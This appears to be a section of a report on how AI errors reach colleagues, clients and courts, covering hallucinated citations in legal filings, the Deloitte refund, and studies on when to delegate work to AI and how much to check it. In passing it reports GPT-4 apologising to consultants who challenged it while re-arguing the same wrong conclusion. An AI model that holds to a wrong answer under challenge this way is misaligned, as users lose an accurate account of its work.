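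## When an error reaches colleagues, clients or courts

If the events coordinator had sent out the first revised timetable unchecked, the school gardens speakers would have had to ask where their session had gone, and somebody would have been scheduled in two rooms at 11 o'clock. They would also have had less information than the coordinator, who had the original timetable and knew that an AI had rewritten it.

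### Polished work with little in it

AI output can make work for other people even when it contains no false statements. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, use the word "workslop" for AI-made content that passes for good work but has too little substance to move a task forward. For example, a manager choosing between three suppliers might get six tidy pages about what each one does and nothing about prices. The sender has saved an hour, but the manager has to read the pages, notice that the prices are missing and find them.

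Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Dealing with each piece took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes, according to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop’*. Fortune (2025) gives the estimated cost as $186 per employee per month, or over $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 people. These amounts are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% or so who receive workslop, since for all 10,000 employees it would come to about $22 million a year.

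The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents considered 15.4% of all the work content they received to be workslop. Someone who gets five documents or long emails a day would then receive about 15 pieces of workslop a month and spend about 30 hours dealing with them, at the average of about two hours each. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's monthly cost of $186, which pays for only a few hours of an office worker's time. Respondents probably thought of the worst cases when they estimated how long one piece takes.

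The survey has other weaknesses. Recipients often can't know whether a colleague used AI, so some of them may have blamed it for a vague memo that somebody wrote by hand. The survey also didn't measure how much time people lost to bad memos before chat assistants existed, so not all of the two hours can be attributed to AI. BetterUp advertises its own platform as the solution. The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers believe they receive such material, but its dollar figures are little more than guesses.

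In January 2026, the careers website Resume.org asked 1,146 US managers about AI-related mistakes by the people who report to them (HCAMag's *Workers’ AI errors proving costly to employers*). Seven in ten had seen at least one in the past year. 44% said co-workers had suffered, nearly 40% said clients had, and 59% had spent extra time correcting or redoing work themselves. The poll covered errors more generally and didn't repeat the BetterUp study, so it can't show whether workslop has become more or less common. Managers could also report only the mistakes they had noticed and traced to AI.

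### Invented law in court filings

Courts publish their decisions, so errors that reach them are much better documented than those that reach only colleagues or clients. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Most of the entries concern false citations. Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

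The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, mainly credits better models and tools. He may be right, but the most recent counts are probably too low. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded a total of 2,184 on 12 October, and the database grew by 150 over the next six weeks. That is more than the 117 cases counted for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be decisions from earlier quarters that Charlotin had only just found.

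Of the 1,492 US cases in the database in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. But the number involving lawyers rose quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In most of the lawyers' cases, the court's decision doesn't identify the AI tool. When it does, ChatGPT is the most common, but 30 to 40 cases involved products sold specifically to lawyers.

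None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The errors may also be getting harder to find. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, observes that false quotations from real cases now often appear in place of invented cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds that AI can produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. The database would rarely include such an argument, since every citation in it might be correct.

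### A rule that the judge had never seen

In March 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement, because he was moving to another firm. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his work as a liquidator (the person who winds up a company). The judge doubted that the court could do this and asked what gave it the power.

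A junior lawyer put the question to the firm's AI tool. The firm then wrote to the court that the power was in Rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, and quoted what it presented as the rule's text. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, writes that he was surprised, because he had looked at that part of the rules from time to time and had never seen such a power. He opened the rule on the government's legislation website and found that it deals with who may apply for a transfer. He then searched the whole set of rules for phrases from the letter and found none.

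When the court asked Pinsent Masons where the words had come from, the firm replied that they were a "summary conclusion" and that it had never intended them as a direct quotation, although the first letter had introduced them with "provides as follows". It apologised, but still maintained that the court could order the release. The Law Gazette reports that the junior lawyer had used AI for this reply as well. It resembles GPT-4's responses to the consultants who challenged it, which also combined an apology with a new defence of the same conclusion.

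Mullen ordered the firm to explain itself, and it handed over transcripts of the junior lawyer's chats. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they showed that the lawyer had adopted the AI's answer without question. Pinsent Masons reported itself to the solicitors' regulator. The judge decided that this and the public criticism in his ruling were a sufficient sanction (Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor used AI to draft misleading letters to court*). He named the senior associate and the partner who had failed to supervise the work, but not the junior. The clients, whom he considered blameless, hired new solicitors and got their transfer in May.

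Nobody opposed this application, so no other lawyer had a reason to read the letter critically. Judges deal with such applications among their daily paperwork, with no time set aside for them. A judge who knew that part of the rules less well could easily have accepted the quotation and granted a release that the court may have had no power to grant.

### Real cases with invented quotations

*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, concerns Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with 30 years' experience. Derence Fivehouse was suing over a change in the medication that a military health programme covers, and Renfer had to write a brief opposing his request to add material to the official record. Renfer said he accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. He filed the result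 the next day without checking the quotations. The judge didn't believe this explanation, partly because Renfer still had a week before the deadline.

All three appeal court decisions at issue were real, so a search for their names would have found them. But several quotations appeared nowhere in the decisions, and the brief credited the courts with rulings they hadn't made. It also cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. Fivehouse pointed out the false quotations in his reply. The judge noted that Renfer's legal arguments were valid in themselves, so somebody who knew this area of law could have read the brief and agreed with it.

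Renfer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He mentioned AI only at a hearing in March 2026, when the judge took him through the false quotations one by one. According to news reports cited in the ruling, the Justice Department fired him the next day. The judge publicly reprimanded him and wrote that he would have gone further if Renfer hadn't already lost his job and his reputation.

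The judge also asks what would have happened if nobody had noticed. Some judges don't have time to verify every citation, and some clients can't afford to have a lawyer look up every case the other side cites. The judge therefore expects courts to move from reprimands to harsher penalties. Harsher penalties may make lawyers more careful, but they don't help someone who loses a case because of an invented quotation that nobody checked.

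### When the client pays for the lawyer's error

Neither of those rulings penalised the client. In February 2026, Judge Failla penalised Affable Avenue in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* after its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had kept filing false citations for months. A toy maker had accused Affable Avenue and other companies of trademark infringement. Feldman's June 2025 brief cited at least 13 cases that didn't exist and 8 real ones with false quotations.

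Joel MacMull, who represented another of the accused companies, emailed Feldman a full list of the errors two days later and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription. He also wanted MacMull to check the new draft. MacMull refused and told the court. Feldman's written answer to the judge contained another false quotation, and a brief he submitted in August cited another case that didn't exist.

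The judge removed Affable's filings from the case and entered a default judgment, so the company lost without a decision on its defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy now would be to sue its lawyer. The outcome is extreme, and the lawyer had several chances to stop before it. But Affable was in a bad position from the start, because clients who aren't lawyers usually rely on their lawyer to know whether a case exists.

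### A consultant's report for the Australian government

A report to a client has no opposing side paid to find mistakes in it. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published the report in July 2025.

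On 22 August, a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found many errors. Rishniw (2025), in *Urgent response requested*, passed the list to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. Deloitte had cited two books by a legal scholar, one of them on five pages. The scholar confirmed that neither book existed. Deloitte had also cited a real article under the wrong title. The article argued against overly strict conditions on welfare, but Deloitte had used it to support a point about designing the computer system. Fortune identifies the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University and adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

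The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that it had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format the references, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. To complete a reference, a model has to supply missing details, which it may invent. Nobody checked the result, perhaps because formatting references sounds like a harmless clerical job.

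Tania Rishniw, the department's deputy secretary, objected that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without telling the department that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 (about 22% of the contract), and it did.

Deloitte delivered a corrected report in September, after its chief risk officer oversaw a review of the whole document. The firm said the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. It could well be right, because much of the work concerned computer code, not legal scholarship. But a reader who has found four false references has good reason to doubt the pages nobody has checked, and Rishniw warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine the credibility of the analysis.

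### Records of what somebody said

Anyone can look up a book title, but the next person to read a doctor's note about a private conversation usually has nothing to compare it with. Some doctors now use AI tools that listen to an appointment and write the note. An audit in Ontario found that tools intended for the province's doctors had produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information. A Canadian broadcaster reported on the audit in May 2026, and the report appears on home.social's *#aihallucinations*, a page that collects social media posts. The audit examined how the tools were bought, so it is evidence that they make these errors, but not that a wrong note harmed a patient.

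Suppose a patient says they have just started taking a blood thinner, but the note records that they have just stopped. The doctor might notice the error if they read the note straight after the appointment. A surgeon who reads the note a month later has no reason to doubt it and may plan an operation around it. The best time to check a note is therefore within minutes, while the doctor still remembers the conversation.

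AI use can also obscure which parts of a court statement came from the witness. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises reporting on 2026 court cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and get the highest possible sentence. A judge reading the statement would have had no way to tell which feelings were the mother's and which came from Copilot. The Court of Appeal let the four-year sentence stand, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

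### Why hidden use makes errors harder to trace

Many people don't tell their colleagues when they have used AI. Lockey and Gillespie report that 61% of employees in their survey had avoided revealing their AI use and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. The survey covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries and was part of a larger study with KPMG that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. These are percentages of people, so they don't measure how much of the material in circulation is undisclosed AI output.

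People have an understandable reason to keep quiet about using AI. In the BetterUp survey, about half the respondents saw colleagues who had sent them workslop as less capable or reliable. But a reader who doesn't know that a model completed the references won't think to search for the titles. Half of the workers in the Melbourne survey said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, which removes a person who might have noticed a mistake.

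Once somebody finds an error, they need to know what else the AI wrote. In a 2026 case described by Legal Futures, lawyers at the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, cited two authorities that didn't exist. A junior barrister's document repeated both citations, and nobody noticed the error at the first stage of the appeal. The barrister later questioned the citations internally, shortly before the other side did. The lawyers left them out of their next written argument but didn't tell the court they were false. Managers then had to review 78 other cases that the same prosecution lawyer had handled.

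If the lawyer had marked the AI-written passages, the managers could have started with those. The repeated citations also show how an error can gain credibility as it spreads, because a reader who sees two lawyers cite the same authority in separate documents may reasonably assume that at least one of them has read it.

### How the errors came out and who answered for them

The table compares the cases with the best records.

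| Case | Check that would have caught it | Who found it | How it was put right | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsent Masons | Looking up the rule | The judge | New solicitors obtained the order | The firm and two supervising lawyers |
| Fivehouse | Searching each decision for the quoted words | The other party | A new lawyer took over, and the office retrained its staff | The lawyer, who lost his job |
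| Flycatcher | Searching for the case names | Another defendant's lawyer | The court refused a corrected brief | The lawyer, and the client through a default judgment |
| Crown Prosecution Service | Searching for the two authorities | A junior barrister, then the other side | The lawyers dropped the citations, and managers reviewed 78 cases | The service, which had to explain the error in court |
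| Deloitte | Searching for the book titles | An academic in the same field | A corrected report and a partial refund | The firm |

Each of these checks takes minutes per citation and requires no special skill. The people who found the errors either knew the subject well or had an interest in proving the document wrong. An internal memo or a routine client report often has no such reader, so an error in one may go undetected for much longer than the roughly seven weeks between the final Deloitte report and the journalist's enquiry.

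Like other published cases, these show how errors reach colleagues, clients or courts, but not how often. They probably also make it look as though outsiders usually catch the errors, because an error that nobody catches can't become a published case.

Nobody in these cases escaped responsibility by blaming the AI. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, the High Court in London held that lawyers must check AI research even when somebody else did it, just as they are responsible for relying on a trainee's work. Mullen accepted that the lawyers at Pinsent Masons had probably been under pressure, but said this didn't excuse the failure to check (Canadian Lawyer's *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons*). The person or firm whose name is on the document is responsible for it. This is fair to the recipient, but it can be hard on a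 supervisor who didn't know that a junior colleague had used AI.

What people do after an error is discovered can matter as much as the error. The Fivehouse ruling mentions a public defender in the same district who voluntarily told the court about her false citations and was allowed to file a corrected document. In Fletcher, the lawyer blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Judges have the discretion to reward honesty, but a client or an employer might be less lenient.

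A correction also has to cover whatever depended on the error. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted invented cases from a document but left in the legal claims those cases had supported. The court called this a cover-up. Likewise, if the sender of an office report removes a false reference, they also have to check whether the sentence it supported is still true, and tell everyone who may already have used it.

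## Choosing what to hand over and how much to check

Deloitte's invented books came from completing and formatting a list of references, a job that looked safe to hand over. People often decide quickly what to hand over, by asking how hard the job would be for a person. This can mislead even professionals who know the work well.

### Two tasks that looked equally hard

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (*Organization Science*, March 2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. They call it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

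About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through up to 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into groups of customers and writing a press release. The other half advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. In each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

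On the shoe tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher. Those who had done worse on an earlier test without AI gained the most, but stronger consultants gained too.

The brand task had the opposite result. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given both sources.

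| Brand task | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and the introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The share of wrong recommendations therefore more than doubled, from about 15% to about 35%. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the GPT-4 users' arguments as more coherent, even among people who had got it wrong. A manager would have received the bad advice sooner and in a more convincing form. The people with the extra introduction did worst, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is small and could be chance.

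These results are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 dates from spring 2023, and a model from late 2026 might well find the clue in the interview notes. The researchers also designed the brand task to be hard for GPT-4 and tried it out beforehand, so the drop of 19 percentage points shows what can happen but not how often.

The consultants' difficulty noticing the problem may last longer. The brand task resembled the cases the firm uses in job interviews, so the consultants were working in their own field, but many still submitted the wrong answer. The evidence on their judgement is indirect, because nobody asked them to predict which tasks would suit GPT-4.

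The study of consultants who challenged GPT-4 and got apologies and further arguments seems to come from the same sessions, because the two GPT-4 groups on the brand task add up to 244 people, the number Stackpole gives. If so, that also weakens Downes's doubt that the task had a correct answer, since more than four in five of the consultants without AI arrived at the same answer.

### Easy questions and occasional mistakes

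Today's models do so well on easy questions that a user may stop expecting mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

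The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of this drop comes from a small error rate compounding over several answers. If its errors are unrelated, a model that gets each answer right 97% of the time will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The five models also got at least one answer right in every group of related questions, so they had the ability, and their errors are hard to predict.

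In the test, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Figures that a model reads from a photographed chart therefore deserve a closer check than figures from a typed table.

Error rates on ordinary easy work are probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues at Google kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and such a mistake would look absurd. Still, small error rates add up when a job has many parts. A model that read each of 20 figures correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time.

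### How much time people think they save

A user choosing what to hand over also needs to know how long the work takes with the model, and people can badly misjudge this. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 experienced software developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

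The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from projects they already worked on. For each task, they had a random 50% chance of being allowed to use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

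The slowdown may not apply to many other people. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, with strict rules about quality. They already knew their code well, so they had little to gain from the AI tools and a lot to explain to them. Somebody who is new to a project, or who wants a short letter in a language they barely speak, is in a different position. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings. The gap between felt and measured time is more worrying, because even after finishing the work, the developers still believed AI had saved them time.

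METR started a second experiment in August 2025, and this time the results suggested that AI saved time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include no effect.

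The true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR treats its figures as a likely lower bound.

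People seem to have some sense of which tasks suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This is only a hint, because it comes from a blogger's analysis of the same skewed sample, but it suggests that a user's ranking of tasks may be more useful than their estimate of the minutes saved.

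### Evidence of real savings

Newer models have almost certainly increased the time saved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone used AI, so this measures the improvement from one model to the next, not the total time saved by using AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because timing the program immediately shows whether a change has helped.

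Records of software work show large gains too, though the gains are smaller for finished products than for code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%. These developers also started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than those without AI, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. The 30% increase in releases is still substantial, but judging by the amount of code alone could overstate it about sixfold.

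The extra work of checking appears to offset some of the gains from AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive. With agents, though, colleagues took longer to review the code, sent more of it back for changes and wrote more comments on it.

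Surveys give higher figures, but the first METR trial is a reason to distrust them. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked 3 times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both can be true, because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing. For example, a researcher might spend an hour instead of two days making an interactive chart that matters little to the project.

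METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured time, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at published work from two of them and judged that both were overstating their gains. In a separate study of chat records from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave it. METR treats this range as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, since it covers only the tasks that people chose to hand over.

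### Hours saved and hours spent supervising

The largest recent survey of time spent supervising AI is *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) by Glean, which sells workplace AI. It covers 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they also spent 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting". According to its Business Wire release, this includes giving the AI background information, supervising and correcting its output, and switching between tools.

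The 6.4 hours were 37% of the time workers spent with AI, so the total must have been about 17 hours a week. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* concludes that more than half of the time saved (6.4 of 11 hours, or 58%) is spent on this extra work, which would leave a net saving of 4.6 hours. But workers who say that AI saves them 11 hours may already have subtracted the time they spend on it, in which case the net saving is still 11. These hours are self-reported, not timed, and the developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

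Glean has an interest in this message. It wants companies to believe that AI saves time, and it blames the loss on a lack of context, which companies like Glean offer to supply. The split is still plausible, and it fits what many scientists told Anthropic about the burden of checking. CIO Dive also reports that three quarters of the workers felt more productive, but only 13% said AI had significantly improved their company's performance.

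In another survey, by contrast, workers told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor revisions, and redid most of the output in only 5% of cases. Tasks that needed less editing didn't consistently save more time. Workers may also have edited little because they checked little, so the 66% isn't a measure of quality.

### A rule for handing over a task

A user can put these considerations together by adding up what a task costs on average when the model does it and the user checks the result:

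cost = b + c + p·r + q·L

Everything is in minutes of work, except p and q, which are chances. The example is a task that takes 60 minutes by hand.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b | Time to brief the model | 5 |
| c | Time to check the result | 10 |
| p | Chance that the result fails and the check catches it | 0.3 |
| r | Time to repair a failure that the check has caught | 40 |
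| q | Chance that the result fails and the check misses it | 0.02 |
| L | Harm done by a failure that the check has missed | varies |

Briefing and checking take 15 minutes every time. Repairs take 40 minutes in 30% of cases, which adds 12 minutes on average. The total is 27 minutes plus 0.02 × L, where L is the number of minutes lost to a missed error. Before counting missed errors, the user saves 33 minutes. Using the model therefore saves time on average as long as L is below 1,650 minutes (33 ÷ 0.02), or about three and a half working days.

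The same sum shows when checking is worthwhile. Without a check, every failure gets through, so the total is b + (p + q)·L. A check adds c minutes and, in a share p of cases, replaces the harm L with the repair r. The check is worth doing when c is less than p(L − r). In the example, 10 must be less than 0.3 × (L − 40), so L must be more than about 73 minutes.

| Harm of a missed error | Cheapest choice in the example |
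|---|---|
| Less than 73 minutes | Use the model and don't check |
| 73 to 1,650 minutes | Use the model and check |
| More than 1,650 minutes | Do it by hand, or find a better check |

A wrong idea in a private brainstorming list does almost no harm, so checking every line would waste time. A wrong room in the conference timetable might waste several hours of the organisers' and speakers' time in total, so it belongs in the middle row. Deloitte's references belong in the last row. The firm repaid A$97,587, equivalent to more than 29,000 minutes of work at an assumed A$200 an hour, not counting the damage to its reputation.

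A better check can help more than a better model. Suppose a colleague spends another 15 minutes checking the result, which cuts the chance of a missed failure from 2% to 0.5%. The average time spent, before counting harm from missed errors, rises from 27 minutes to about 43, but the user can accept a missed error that does harm equivalent to 3,480 minutes instead of 1,650. The extra check is worthwhile once a missed error does more than 1,040 minutes of harm. For Deloitte's reference list, searching for each title would have worked even better.

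### Where the numbers come from

The example assumes a check that catches 30 of every 32 failures. Many people's checks are probably worse. If the check caught only half the failures, p and q would both be 0.16, and using the model would stop being worthwhile at about 240 minutes. That is roughly one seventh of the original limit, even though the model is just as good as before. In a Databox survey, only 5% of business users found every error in an analysis, which suggests that a check this weak is plausible.

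Users can estimate p by noting how often they have to repair a result. They can't do the same for q, since by definition they didn't notice those failures. To estimate q, they have to go back to some finished results and check them much more thoroughly than usual, for example by redoing them by hand.

Even this gives only a rough answer. A user who rechecks 20 results and finds no missed failure can't rule out that q is as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 clean results would happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). With q at 14%, the limit in the example falls from 1,650 minutes to about 236. To rule out anything above 2% with the same confidence, the user would need about 150 clean results. Few people will check that many, so anyone who thinks they are close to the limit should assume they may be over it.

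Time estimates need the same caution. In METR's first trial, the work took about one and a half times as long as the developers remembered. If the 27 minutes in the example were really 40, the limit would drop to about 1,000 minutes. Timing a few tasks, some with the model and some without, would give much better figures than memory.

### What the rule leaves out

An average doesn't show how unevenly the harm is spread. With L at 1,000 minutes, the average time with the model is 47 minutes, which is less than 60. But the user saves time in 49 cases out of 50 and loses about two working days in the other. A large firm can absorb that loss, but a freelancer who loses their only big client through the one bad result can't make up for it with the time saved on the other 49. This matters even more if missed errors are like those in DELEGATE-52, where a few severe failures caused most of the damage.

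The rule also treats work by hand as free of errors, but about 15% of the consultants who did the brand task without AI got it wrong. If a person working by hand would let through an error of the same size 1% of the time, the limit in the example doubles to 3,300 minutes. If that rate is 2% or more, the model is the better choice however high the stakes.

The rule gives a sensible answer only when L includes the losses of everyone the error reaches, including the client in *Flycatcher* who lost a lawsuit through the lawyer's false citations. A sender who skips the check saves 10 minutes, but the recipients of poor work can lose far more. If L includes only the sender's losses, applying the rule will lead to handing over nearly everything. Some harms, such as a wrong drug in a medical note, can't be converted into minutes, and for these a low q doesn't justify skipping the check.

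Lost skill is harder to account for because it changes the other numbers over time. A person who no longer writes code or drafts contracts may get worse at judging them, which would raise both c and q. Some of the engineers whom Anthropic (2025) interviewed worried about this, since they need the same skills to write code and to criticise it. None of the studies discussed here measured how quickly this happens. A cautious user might occasionally do a task by hand even when the rule favours handing it over, and count the extra time as practice.

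For work that nobody would have done by hand, the user should ask whether the result is worth the 27 minutes plus the risk, rather than compare that time with sixty minutes by hand. Sometimes it won't be worth it. The developer who spent more than 20 minutes on animations that the web page didn't need saved time compared with making them by hand, but the animations had no value.

### How Anthropic's staff decide

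In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in about 59% of their work and being 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work. Some took the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others took it to include work that needs a light check.

Their reasons for handing over a task match the rule quite well, although they had presumably never written it down.

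| What they hand over | What it corresponds to in the rule |
|---|---|
| Work that is easy to verify | Low c, and a low q |
| Throwaway code where quality isn't critical | Low L |
| Self-contained parts of a project | Low b, because there is less to explain |
| Simple work in an area they don't know well | A long time by hand |
| Boring or repetitive work | Nothing, since the rule counts all minutes alike |

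One engineer doesn't usually use Claude for tasks that would take less than 10 minutes. This is consistent with the rule, since briefing and checking alone take 15 minutes in the example. Another said that explaining how the team's code works would take longer than doing the job, which means b is high. Staff also tended to keep high-level design and decisions that depend on taste or knowledge of the organisation, which are slow to explain and hard to check.

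They disagreed on whether to use Claude inside or outside their own expertise. Claude saves more time on unfamiliar work, but the user is also more likely to miss a failure. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem that only someone with experience would recognise. Many of them handed over simple, unfamiliar tasks, which is a reasonable compromise as long as the tasks are as simple as they look.

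Some people reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Anthropic suggests that those who save time choose tasks they can verify quickly. It also counted a 67% rise in completed code changes per engineer per day when it adopted Claude Code. That count is more reliable than the self-reports, but engineers can also raise it by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

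Anthropic sells Claude. Its engineers also had early access to the newest models and worked in a field where tests can expose many mistakes, so an office worker with the same habits might not do as well. The survey is also more than a year old, and Claude Opus 4 was the company's best model at the time. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports a newer survey of about 9,700 Claude users. The headline goes further than the published breakdown, in which 33% said AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and about 4% said all of them. About half the users therefore put the figure at 30% or more. The survey also asked what AI could handle, which is a looser question than what people can hand over without supervision.

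### When people use the model too little

People can also lose time by checking too much or rejecting good output. In the example, if a missed error wastes 100 minutes, using the model and checking its output takes 29 minutes on average, so someone who insists on working by hand loses an average of 31 minutes per task. This underreliance attracts less attention than overreliance, probably because it produces no embarrassing errors.

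In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without background information about the patient. The background information improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't reliably help, although the AI was good enough that they should have.

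Part of the reason was that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. If the same shadow on an X-ray misleads both a radiologist and an AI, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. A radiologist who trusts the AI too little when it disagrees may therefore still be too reassured when it agrees.

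Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found something similar in an online fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025). People adjusted their judgements too little in response to the AI's, more because they overestimated their own accuracy than because they underestimated the AI's. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so the same person can evidently rely on a model to save effort and still ignore it when it is right.

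Both papers recommend dividing cases between people and the AI rather than having them work together on every case. In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing. For the radiologists, the best arrangement also gave most cases to either the AI or a person alone.

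This is harder to do with a chat assistant. The AIs in these experiments gave a probability for each case, which the researchers could compare with the truth, but a chat assistant usually gives a fluent answer without one. This difference may also explain why the doctors in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice from ChatGPT, while the radiologists made too little use of good predictions. A written argument is probably more persuasive than a percentage, though no experiment described here has compared the two directly.

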